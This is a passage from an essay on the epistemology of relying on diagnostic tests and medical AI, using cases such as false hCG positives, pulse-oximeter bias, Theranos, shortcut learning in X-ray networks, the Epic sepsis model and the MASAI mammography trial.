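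Laboratories have two cheap ways to check for this. hCG passes into the urine, but heterophile antibodies are too large to pass through healthy kidneys, so a positive blood test and a negative urine test together suggest a false positive. The urine check misleads in a very small percentage of cases, according to *A phantom human chorionic gonadotropin in the case of molar pregnancy*. The laboratory can also dilute the blood in steps. If the reading comes from hCG, a sample that reads 200 should read about 100 at half strength and 50 at a quarter, but readings caused by heterophile antibodies often do not fall in proportion.

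### The Rufer case

The Seattle Times' *Trial unraveling woman's misdiagnosis* (2001) describes the case of Jennifer Rufer, a 22-year-old from Washington State who sought help for irregular bleeding in January 1998. A blood test made by Abbott Laboratories showed a high level of the pregnancy hormone hCG. She was not pregnant, so her doctors at the University of Washington Medical Center feared a gestational trophoblastic tumour, a rare cancer of placental tissue that also produces the hormone. They repeated the test 44 times, and the result was high every time.

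Chemotherapy did not bring the level down, so Rufer had a hysterectomy. Pathologists found no tumour in her womb, and the level stayed high. Her oncologist, Hisham Tamimi, ordered more chemotherapy and a scan, which showed suspicious spots on her lungs. Surgeons removed part of a lung, but the level was still high. Around the end of the year, a different test kit and a review of her blood samples at Yale University led doctors to conclude that she had probably never had cancer. By then, according to CBS News, she had had eight months of chemotherapy and six operations. Justice Fairhurst (2005) later wrote for the Washington Supreme Court in *Rufer v. Abbott Laboratories* that none of the treatment "turned out to be medically warranted".

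The most likely cause of the 44 readings was a heterophile antibody that was in her blood every time, in which case the later readings added almost nothing to the first. Together they must still have looked like overwhelming evidence. If the test wrongly flagged one healthy woman in 100 and the errors were independent, the chance of 44 errors in a row would be one in 10⁸⁸.

Her doctors should also have been cautious because the cancer is rare. According to *Management of Chemoresistant and Quiescent Gestational Trophoblastic Disease*, about 2% of women of reproductive age have a low positive reading without any placental tissue to cause it. That figure seems high, but even if the true rate were a hundredth of it, two women in 10,000 would have such a reading, and the cancer is probably rarer than that. Instead, the doctors made each contrary finding fit their diagnosis. When the womb contained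 no tumour, Tamimi reasoned that one usually sees it, "but not always". Vedder had made a similar mistake with syphilis patients who stayed positive after treatment.

A urine test would very probably have exposed the error in minutes, and a series of dilutions within a day or so. CBS News reports that the doctor did not try a separate test until he had begun treating her for cancer. *A phantom human chorionic gonadotropin* mentions a group of 83 women with false positives, 62 of whom received unnecessary chemotherapy or a hysterectomy.

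Abbott acknowledged that its test could give false readings, and argued that the doctors should have known this. David Eschenbach, acting chair of obstetrics and gynaecology at the University of Washington, answered in the university's *The Rufer verdict* (2001) that Abbott could have warned physicians with "a simple mailing". The Rufers sued both Abbott and the university, and won. Someone had known how the test could fail, but the knowledge had not reached the people deciding whether to operate.

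### Biotin

A test can also start to fail because the people being tested have changed. Many laboratory tests use biotin, or vitamin B7, because it binds tightly to a protein called streptavidin. Typically, the maker attaches biotin to one of the antibodies and coats a surface with streptavidin, which catches that antibody and whatever it has bound. People who take large doses of biotin, which shops sell for hair, skin and nails, have a lot of it loose in their blood. The loose biotin occupies the streptavidin, so the machine washes away antibodies along with the substance they have bound, and the result is too low.

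In tests for small molecules such as thyroid hormones, by contrast, a weaker signal usually means more of the substance, so biotin, which weakens the signal, makes the results too high. Someone who knows a test's design can therefore work out the direction of the error before seeing a wrong result.

Boxler (2019), in *FDA Warns of Biotin Interference in Lab Assays*, reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, first warned of the interference in 2017, after reports of harm and one death. It updated the warning in 2019 because reports kept arriving. The FDA was especially worried about tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, because a falsely low result could lead a doctor to send home someone who is having a heart attack. Some makers had fixed their tests by then. FDA's *Biotin Interference with Troponin Lab Tests* lists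 the tests that had not been fixed, with 17 entries from six companies.

The original error rates of these tests may have been accurate for the people studied. They stopped applying when more patients began taking large doses of biotin, and a laboratory could not have detected the change from the results alone.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and measures how much each varies with the pulse. If T is the average amount of light that gets through and ΔT is the change with each beat, the device calculates

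R = (ΔT_red / T_red) / (ΔT_infrared / T_infrared)

The maker then measures saturation directly in volunteers' blood and fits a line, saturation = C₁ − C₂ × R, where C₁ and C₂ are the constants that best fit those measurements. This black-box calibration works for people whose fingers affect the light in the same way as the volunteers' did.

In 2020 doctors at the University of Michigan looked at hospital patients whose oximeters read 92% to 96%, which would usually reassure a doctor. They compared each reading with a blood sample taken within ten minutes and counted how often the true oxygen saturation was below 88%, which is dangerously low.

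| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

Pooling all the Michigan measurements gives a rate of 5.3%, less than half that for Black patients. Researchers already knew of the problem. According to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, the first report that some oximeters read too high in people with dark skin came in 2005.

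Race is only a rough guide to skin colour, so Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin tone directly in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested 903 intensive care patients with five oximeter models that the National Health Service had given people in England to use at home during the pandemic. Readings averaged only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin, but many patients were close to the cut-off. When true saturation was 92% or less, the oximeters read above 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of measurements on lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% on darker skin, depending on the model. False alarms were less common on darker skin, as expected if the readings were too high.

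*Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) traces the error to the oximeter's light-emitting diodes, which emit a band of wavelengths rather than one. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs the shorter wavelengths more strongly, so the red light that reaches the blood has a longer average wavelength. At these longer wavelengths, blood with oxygen and blood without it differ less in how much light they absorb, which makes R too small and the estimated saturation too high. If melanin dimmed all wavelengths equally, it would cancel out of R. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports an experiment on live pigs in which pigment did make the red signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen.

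If this explanation is right, calibrating with different volunteers would only change which patients get inaccurate readings. Usually, about 85% of the volunteers have light skin. If most had dark skin, the fitted line would give readings that were too low for people with light skin. Light of a single wavelength would remove the cause, because melanin could dim the light but not shift its wavelength. Benner and colleagues estimate that this would reduce missed cases by 83% in Black patients and 65% in White patients. These percentages are rough, because the researchers extrapolated from two group averages to skin with no melanin. However, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* describes a pilot study in which a laser device gave almost the same readings on dark and light skin, as the explanation predicts.

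Knowing the optics also helps people foresee failures unrelated to skin. An ordinary oximeter cannot distinguish haemoglobin carrying oxygen from haemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide. It may therefore give a normal reading in life-threatening carbon monoxide poisoning, as *Pulse Oximetry* notes. An accuracy study of ordinary patients might include no such cases.

US rules still do not require makers to solve the skin-colour problem. The FDA's current guidance dates from 2013 and only recommends testing on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review reports an analysis that found a term for race, ethnicity or skin colour in only 25% of the summaries accompanying FDA clearances since 2016. In January 2025 the agency published new recommendations on testing and labelling in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft marked "Not for implementation". According to MedTech Dive,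 the draft also recommends that makers check models already on sale, and the FDA plans to list online the oximeters labelled as working equally well across skin tones. By October 2026 the agency had not finished the guidance, which will not be binding even when final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is among the FDA's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which it will publish if resources permit.

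### Gears and black boxes

In *Gears vs Behavior*, John Wentworth, a researcher who writes about AI safety, uses a sealed gearbox to explain in general terms what knowledge of a mechanism adds. Someone who recorded how the output shaft turns for every turn of the input shaft could predict the box's behaviour perfectly. But two boxes with different gears can behave identically, so the record would not show which gears are inside. A "gears-level" model also makes predictions about the inside of the box, which people could disprove by opening it.

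Knowing the mechanism matters once something changes. If a gear loses a tooth, the output shaft's motion can't be predicted from the gearbox's past record, but someone who knows the gears can work it out and knows which part to replace. Similarly, someone who knew how troponin tests used biotin could have predicted how the popularity of biotin supplements would affect the results.

Working out a mechanism takes effort. *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, also by Wentworth, compares it to studying a maze. Trial and error will usually find one route, but someone who notices a long chain of walls with a single opening learns something that helps with every route through the maze. Knowledge of heterophile antibodies is useful in the same way, because they can interfere with almost any test that sandwiches its target between animal antibodies.

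Better counting would have found all these failures, but knowing how a test works helps investigators decide what to count. They could have tested women in the tenth week of pregnancy, or reported oximeter errors separately for each skin colour. But thirty yes-or-no facts about patients define more than a billion groups, and no study could measure an error rate in each. An oximeter's light has to pass through skin, so anyone who knows how the device works has a reason to check skin colour early. From counting, Rufer's doctors would also have learned that repeat tests often agree, but not which second test could fail independently of the first.

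But the mechanism people believe in may be false. mr-hire, in *When Gears Go Wrong*, mostly agrees with Wentworth but questions whether gears-level models are always worth the effort, and Alignment Forum's *Gears-Level* warns that "Gears-ness is not the same as goodness". The cardiologists who suppressed extra heartbeats had a gears-level model, and acting on it killed some of their patients. Believing in a false mechanism can be worse than knowing none, because it makes people confident about cases they have not checked.

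The best protection against a mistaken explanation of the mechanism is to test its predictions. If a heterophile antibody is causing a positive blood test, the urine test should usually be negative. If melanin is shifting the light from LEDs, a laser should remove most of the bias. Wassermann's theory implied that extracts of uninfected liver should not work, but they did. Even a correct explanation does not replace an error rate, since knowing how heterophile antibodies cause false positives does not help estimate how many women have them.

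### Who has to know

Rufer did not need to understand heterophile antibodies, as long as somebody who did could influence her treatment. Most patients rely on a chain of such people, starting with the manufacturer's scientists. For an hCG blood test in the United States, these scientists add common drugs and other substances to samples to find out which ones interfere with the result. They can also add extra animal antibodies to the test to bind heterophile ones, and they describe the test's known limits in a leaflet for laboratories.

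Before selling the test, the manufacturer normally has to show the FDA that the test is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The FDA also inspects factories. According to the Los Angeles Times (1999), Abbott agreed that year to pay the government $100 million and stop making almost 300 medical tests, to settle allegations about its manufacturing. The FDA said the company had broken the agency's rules for six years despite warnings, so problems can be slow to get fixed even after an inspection finds them.

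The laboratory that uses the test runs regular checks on control samples whose hormone level it already knows. The readings vary slightly by chance. Under one common rule, staff hold back patients' results if a control reading is more than three standard deviations from its expected value, which would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. This rule can catch a bad batch of chemicals or a machine that has drifted.

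Outside organisations check the laboratories by sending them proficiency samples whose values the laboratories do not know. For hCG, US rules require five samples three times a year, and a laboratory must normally get at least four of the five right. Staff must handle the samples like patients' samples and may not compare answers with other laboratories. Because many laboratories receive the same samples, the organisers may also notice when one manufacturer's test disagrees with the rest.

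None of these checks would have helped Rufer, because neither the controls nor the proficiency samples contained her antibodies. Finding errors that depend on the patient requires doctors to notice results that do not fit and report them. If a manufacturer learns that its test may have contributed to a death or serious injury, it generally has 30 days to tell the FDA. A single strange result could have many causes, but people who compare dozens of reports may find what the patients have in common. The manufacturer can then warn users, redesign the test or recall it. Several makers of troponin tests had to choose among these options after the reports about biotin.

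### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, avoided most of these checks. It claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger, and from 2013 it offered them to the public in pharmacies. It ran the tests in its own laboratories instead of selling its machines, and at the time the FDA did not usually review such tests before patients used them. Theranos published almost no comparisons with established methods and treated its technology as a trade secret.

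In October 2015 The Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos ran only a small share of its tests on its own device and the rest on ordinary machines from other companies. It sometimes diluted the tiny samples to make enough liquid for these machines, which can make results less accurate. Former employees said that it had also used ordinary machines for its proficiency samples. If so, its scores were not evidence of its own device's accuracy. Government inspectors then found problems at its California laboratory that they considered an immediate danger to patients, and in 2016 Theranos withdrew two years of results from the device. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. At the trial, Brittany Gould, a customer, testified that a Theranos hCG test had led her nurse practitioner to tell her she was losing her pregnancy, but she later had a healthy baby.

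A pharmacy customer could not easily have told Theranos from an honest laboratory, because both would have given her a number from a machine she did not understand. The main problem was concealment, not a lack of understanding inside the company. Some employees knew that the device was unreliable, but Theranos kept this from anyone who could act on it until employees spoke to regulators and a journalist. People who look for failures therefore have to be able to report them without the seller's permission.

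### Amending premise 2

Relying on a test is reasonable because somebody has measured its error rate in the intended use, and because there are people who can notice failures, explain them and warn those who rely on the test. Premise 2 gives only the measured error rate as the reason. Rufer's case shows that this is not enough, because a test can have a low error rate overall and still be wrong about one patient every time.

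Nobody needs to know the whole mechanism for this. Psychiatrists cannot explain how lithium steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it from the body, so they can explain why an ordinary dose poisons a patient with failing kidneys. Serologists in 1930 could not explain why the Wassermann test gave false positives in healthy people, so on the amended premise doctors had much less reason to rely on it for screening than for patients with a chancre or a rash.

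## Whether the argument carries over to AI built for one task

A program that reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) resembles a diagnostic test in that it takes one kind of input and gives one kind of output. Investigators should therefore be able to count its mistakes in the same way (premise 3). Premise 4, that no other difference matters, is harder to defend because a neural network can rely on features of an image that nobody anticipated.

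### London's case for accuracy before explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot explain. Demanding explanations makes sense in structural engineering, he says, because engineers know nearly all the causes that determine whether a bridge will stand. Doctors know far less about the body. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium, though how it works remains uncertain. Medical theories have also often been wrong, so London trusts a careful trial more than the theory behind a treatment. He cites Aristotle's remark that someone who knows from experience that chicken is healthy can do better at keeping people healthy than someone who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean.

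London concludes that accuracy should take priority over explanation in medical programs. If an opaque program detects more disease than a simple one, preferring the simple one harms patients, and he calls that preference "simply a lethal prejudice" when nothing offsets the harm. But he sets strict conditions. He wants regulators to limit each program to the tasks for which it has been validated. Developers should test it on data from several places, look for the conditions under which it fails, and compare it with ordinary care in a trial. Hospitals should then keep checking it.

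The comparison with lithium leaves out one difference. A psychiatrist who can't explain how lithium works can still say why a particular patient should take it, because she has bipolar disorder and trials found fewer relapses on the drug. A doctor who passes on a program's diagnosis may have no idea what in the image led to it. However, most doctors are in much the same position with a blood test. They can tell the patient how often such a result is right, which is usually reason enough to order the next test.

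### Hinton's surgeon

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between an AI surgeon that cured 90% of its patients but could not explain how it worked and a human surgeon who cured 80%. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

If the two figures apply to the person choosing, the AI surgeon is clearly better. But the figures could be accurate and still mislead. Suppose each surgeon has operated on 1,000 people, and the AI surgeon mostly received those with early cancers. (These numbers are invented.)

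| | AI surgeon | Human surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Early cancers cured | 752 of 800 (94%) | 192 of 200 (96%) |
| Advanced cancers cured | 148 of 200 (74%) | 608 of 800 (76%) |
| All cancers cured | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

The AI surgeon has the better overall record even though it is worse for both kinds of patient. A trial that assigned patients to the two surgeons at random would reveal that the AI is worse, because each surgeon would then get a similar mix of cancers. Explaining how the AI works would not reveal this.

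### A randomised trial of mammography

Researchers in Sweden have run such a trial for an AI program that helps radiologists read mammograms. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, the program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

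*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the final results, including the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years.

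| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| of whom had cancer | 338 | 262 |
| of whom did not | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings by radiologists, and nobody had to know which features of the images the program used.

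The result for interval cancers is less certain than some reports made it sound. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 12% fewer with AI (82 versus 93), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The investigators set out to show only that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did.

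The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The researchers assigned women at random, so about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Yet screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, and only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Chance aside, the other 65 were probably cancers of a kind that went undiagnosed in the other group for the full two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Later screening rounds should help settle the matter, since earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find next time.

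These are the error rates of radiologists working with the program, since nobody in the trial relied on the program alone. ecancer also lists the limits that the investigators acknowledge: they used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, their radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and they did not record race or ethnicity. Given the trouble with pulse oximeters, this last gap matters, because without those records nobody can calculate separate error rates for different racial or ethnic groups.

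### Hurricane forecasts

Cancer researchers had to wait two years to count the cancers the screening had missed, whereas hurricane forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right. Google DeepMind trained a neural network on global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The company's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, in a test on storms from 2023 and 2024, the network's three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

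The developers cannot fully explain this success. The network divides the world into squares 28 kilometres wide, though experts had thought that forecasting a storm's strength required far more detail. Google DeepMind calls the reason for its accuracy an open research question. Some people who use the forecasts find this uncomfortable. In an interview for *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry said, "We don't know why they might get a forecast right."

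Forecasters do know how accurate DeepMind's hurricane model has been. Lowry's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026) gives figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. Up to 6 September 2026, the model's errors in predicting where storms would be five days ahead were as much as 30% smaller than those of the center's official forecasts. The model beat the official track forecasts at most ranges for the second year in a row. It predicted storm strength about as well as the center did.

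Europe's main forecasting centre has its own AI model, which predicted the paths of storms well in 2025. But Local 10 reports that its forecasts of their strength were worse than simply using averages from past storms. A single accuracy score could have hidden this difference. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) say in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI models persistently underestimate how strong storms are. When they applied their correction to the model's output for storms from 2025, the error fell to about a third of its original size. The developers found this fault by comparing forecasts with events, and they could reduce it without first working out what the network had learned.

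Forecasters still don't rely on DeepMind's network alone. Its forecasts can swing back and forth every six hours, as they did when Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026. They had the smallest average error for that storm, but the official forecast shifted steadily eastwards, which is more useful for deciding whether to evacuate an island. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), specialists at the center decide which models best fit a given storm and blend them. They can also compare the network's forecasts with those of models that calculate the physics of the atmosphere. When Hurricane Isaias approached Florida in October 2026, the network predicted the right stretch of coast while conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana. But Meszaros reports that the center's blend predicted the storm's strength better.

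Two seasons contain only a few dozen storms, and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to have similar errors. The record is therefore good evidence about ordinary storms but much weaker evidence about a kind that comes once in twenty years.

### Chest X-rays and shortcuts

Some medical AI has done well in its developers' own tests but worse at other hospitals. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. The area under the ROC curve was 0.93 on new images from the same two institutions, but 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

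The likely reason was a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection to it. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. A network could do well by recognising the hospital, for example by the style of the metal markers technicians place in the picture. Zech and colleagues found that networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly, and that ranking patients by hospital alone would have given an area under the curve of 0.86.

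A network can also take a shortcut by detecting signs of treatment instead of the disease. When air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses, doctors may insert a tube, called a chest drain, to remove the air. In 2020 Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network for detecting collapsed lungs and found that most of the images showing the condition also showed a drain. The area under the ROC curve was 0.94 for patients with drains but 0.77 for those without. The network did best on the patients who needed it least, because doctors had already diagnosed and treated them.

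The pandemic brought hundreds of programs for detecting COVID-19 in chest images. Many developers took their images of infected people from different collections than their images of uninfected people, the same mistake that Wu and Zhang appear to have made with photographs of criminals. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on images gathered this way. The networks' area under the curve was above 0.99 on similar images but at most 0.76 on images from other hospitals. The same year, Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of such programs and judged none of the programs fit for clinical use.

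All these investigators could measure error rates without understanding the networks, so the failures do not refute premise 3. But the failures show that testing a network on images set aside from the training data is a poor substitute for testing it in its intended use, because a shortcut works just as well on those images as on the rest.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours, so hospitals would like an early warning. Epic, which supplies many American hospitals with patient-record software, offered a program that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 hospital stays and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the program before outsiders had published a large test of it.

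In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in which the area was only 0.63. They counted these results at a cut-off within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Program gave an alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| Program gave no alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

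Part of the gap arose because Epic had defined sepsis partly by hospitals' billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. The program also counted a doctor's order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so it often flagged patients whose doctors already suspected it. A later Michigan study used only the risk scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, the usual test when they suspect a serious infection. Those scores predicted sepsis about as well as chance.

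Michigan had already switched the alerts off in April 2020, when the arrival of COVID-19 patients set off many false ones. This was a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a tool was validated on and the cases it is now used on. Epic disputed the 2021 findings but changed the program in 2022. It revised the definition of sepsis, made the program rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

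Meeting London's conditions would have prevented most of these problems, because they require validating a tool where it will be used and for the decision it will inform. The hospitals using Epic's tool had an error rate for it, but not one measured on their own patients.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

A case from the 1990s is harder for London to answer. American researchers used patient records to predict which people with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate method. But a simpler program, trained on the same records, produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

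The records did contain that pattern. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Suppose 6% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home, while 10% of other patients die under ordinary hospital care. A program that learned these records perfectly would classify asthmatic patients as low-risk. If the hospital then sent 100 of them home, about 19 more would die than with intensive care.

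Rich Caruana, who had trained the neural network, explained in a 2015 paper with colleagues why the team had decided against using it on patients. They could have corrected the mistake about asthma once they knew of it, but the network had probably learned similar patterns that nobody would find by looking at its weights. Caruana preferred a model that shows how much each factor raises or lowers the risk, because doctors can inspect it and remove an effect that makes no sense.

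London replies that the network was right about what its data could show. The records show who dies under current care, and asthmatic patients who receive intensive care do die less often. Such a network could help a hospital find patients who need more care than they now get. Doctors deciding whom to send home, however, need to know what would happen without treatment, which is a question about causes. London thinks a readable model may even make matters worse, because people may mistake plausible patterns in it for causes.

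London is right about what went wrong, but his solution depends on somebody noticing that the two questions differ. An ordinary accuracy study would not have revealed the difference, because the asthmatic patients in the study would have had intensive care too. The researchers noticed because one program had printed a rule that any doctor would find absurd. A trial in which doctors followed the program's advice would also have exposed the error, but some patients might have died first. Reading a model is therefore an easy way to find mistakes before a trial, even if it can't replace one.

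### Duede's argument that AI fits none of the usual grounds

Duede argues that none of the familiar reasons for relying on an instrument or an expert applies to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

A good record is not enough, he says, because developers obtain it from data that resemble the training data. Real life contains many kinds of cases that are each rare but may be common when taken together. Developers can also train many networks that score equally well on the test but behave quite differently in use. Since the networks are opaque, nobody can tell in advance which will fail.

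A network also lacks the steady physical process that, in his view, justified early trust in telescopes and litmus. In a Geiger counter, his clearest example, a radioactive particle knocks an electron loose in a tube of gas, this electron frees others, and the device registers the resulting charge. A neural network instead calculates its output, and no law of nature connects that calculation to cancer or storms. Computer simulations are also calculations, but scientists know the equations and when they apply, whereas nobody can state the principles that a trained network follows.

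Experts also differ from neural networks because they can give reasons. If a network has reasons, nobody can examine them. A physicist may accept a theorem on the word of a respected mathematician, but only because there is a proof that other mathematicians can check.

Duede thinks scientists can be justified in using deep learning, but that philosophers need a new account of why.

His contrast with physical instruments seems too sharp. A pulse oximeter turns two light signals into an oxygen level with a formula whose two constants come from measurements on volunteers. In AI mammography, X-rays passing through the breast produce an image, which the program turns into a risk score with a formula whose millions of constants come from data on past patients. In both cases, physics connects the input to the patient, and the last step is a calculation fitted to data. The oximeter's steady physics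 did not prevent errors in patients with dark skin, whom its makers had mostly left out of the fitting. A network whose weights no longer change is also steady, and normally gives the same image the same score.

The number of constants still matters because a formula with two constants can respond only to the two signals, while a network can respond to anything in the image, including a metal marker or a drain. Galileo had some reason to expect lenses to work on the sky as they did on buildings, but there is much less reason to expect a network trained in New York to work in Indiana. Premise 4 is therefore false as it stands. The difference affects how far a measured error rate applies to new cases, so users of opaque AI need more measurement, under conditions closer to the intended use, than users of a simple instrument.

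Duede's objection to relying on a record applies to test data that resemble the training data. It has less force against MASAI, whose participants were ordinary women attending the programme in which the AI would be used. Their results are good evidence about the next woman to attend, as long as the women, the machines and the AI stay much the same. Rare cases remain a problem. If the trial included 30 women with an unusual kind of tissue and the AI made no mistakes on them, its error rate for such women could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three.

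### Interpretable models or explanations

Two proposals for making AI less opaque are common. One is to keep the network and add a second program that explains the network's outputs, for example by colouring the parts of an image that affected the result most. The other is to build an interpretable model, which people can follow from the start. A simple one might add up points, such as two for a fever and one for being over 65, and recommend admission at a total of four.

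Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for the second in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She says that explaining a black box afterwards perpetuates bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. Such an explanation only approximates the network. If it matches the network 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

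London assumes that doctors may have to give up accuracy for a model they can read. Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey she co-wrote, says that interpretability often improves accuracy, because people who can read a model can find and fix its mistakes. The pneumonia research supports her. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reported that their readable model predicted deaths at least as well as the opaque methods they compared it with. But their data were lists of facts such as age and blood pressure, and readable models are easy to build for data of that kind. There is currently a trade-off in predicting the paths of hurricanes, where models based on known physics are less accurate than DeepMind's network.

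*Interpretable Machine Learning* also criticises the use of black-box models to choose embryos in fertility treatment, which no randomised trial had tested. Clinics cannot see in real time when such a model goes wrong, so they may have to copy the conditions under which its developers trained it. An embryo's development takes months to judge, and nobody learns how the rejected embryos would have developed. The case for a readable model is therefore stronger in embryo selection than in weather forecasting, where forecasters can soon check their predictions against the weather.

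In *Science* in 2021, Boris Babic and three colleagues agreed with Rudin that explanations after the fact give little real understanding, but they drew a different conclusion. They would let doctors use an opaque program without an explanation if it is more accurate, and they wanted regulators to focus on whether it is safe and effective, through clinical trials where necessary. They worried that a neat but unreliable explanation would give doctors false confidence.

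Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, object that accuracy helps patients only if doctors use the advice well. Suppose doctors alone are right 80% of the time and an opaque program is right 95% of the time. If doctors follow the program in 60% of cases, chosen more or less at random, and rely on themselves in the rest, they are right in 89% of cases overall. If they instead followed an interpretable program in 90% of cases, they would be right in about 91% overall, even if that program was right only 92% of the time. So preferring the more accurate program could harm patients. Hatherley and colleagues do not think explanations after the fact solve this, because a doctor who disagrees with a program learns little from seeing which part of a scan influenced it.

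Experiments on such explanations have had mixed results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with the help of AI. Some saw only the program's answer, and others also saw which areas of the image had influenced it. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% in the first group and 83.8% in the second. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased lungs, so the improvement must have come entirely from fewer false alarms. Specificity was about 68% in the first group and about 77% in the second.

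That program was mostly right, but in 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians one that they had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone over 80. The clinicians' accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. When the program also showed which parts of the X-ray it had used, accuracy still fell by about 9 points, not a clear improvement. Explanations seem to help doctors use good advice, but the ones in this study did not reliably help them recognise bad advice.

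*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can be worth having if it makes doctors and programs more accurate together. Researchers can test this for each program, as MASAI did, by measuring the performance of doctors who use it. Hatherley and colleagues therefore give a good reason to measure how doctors and programs perform together, but not a reason to prefer readable programs in every case.

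Some uses of AI require explanations for a reason unrelated to accuracy. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce resources, fairness requires them to be able to explain the decisions. A patient who loses an intensive care bed to someone else has a claim to know why, and an error rate does not provide the reason.

### How the United States regulates AI devices

The FDA does not generally require makers of medical AI to explain how a program reaches its results. It asks them to state the program's intended use and show that it performs well enough in that use. By 2025 its public list of authorised AI devices had more than 1,200 entries, mostly for radiology. As with other tests, the program usually has to match a device already on the market, and many makers show this with stored images rather than a trial on new patients.

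The FDA asked for more in the case of IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes. In 2018 it became the first authorised program to give a diagnostic result without a doctor's interpretation. Its makers tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%.

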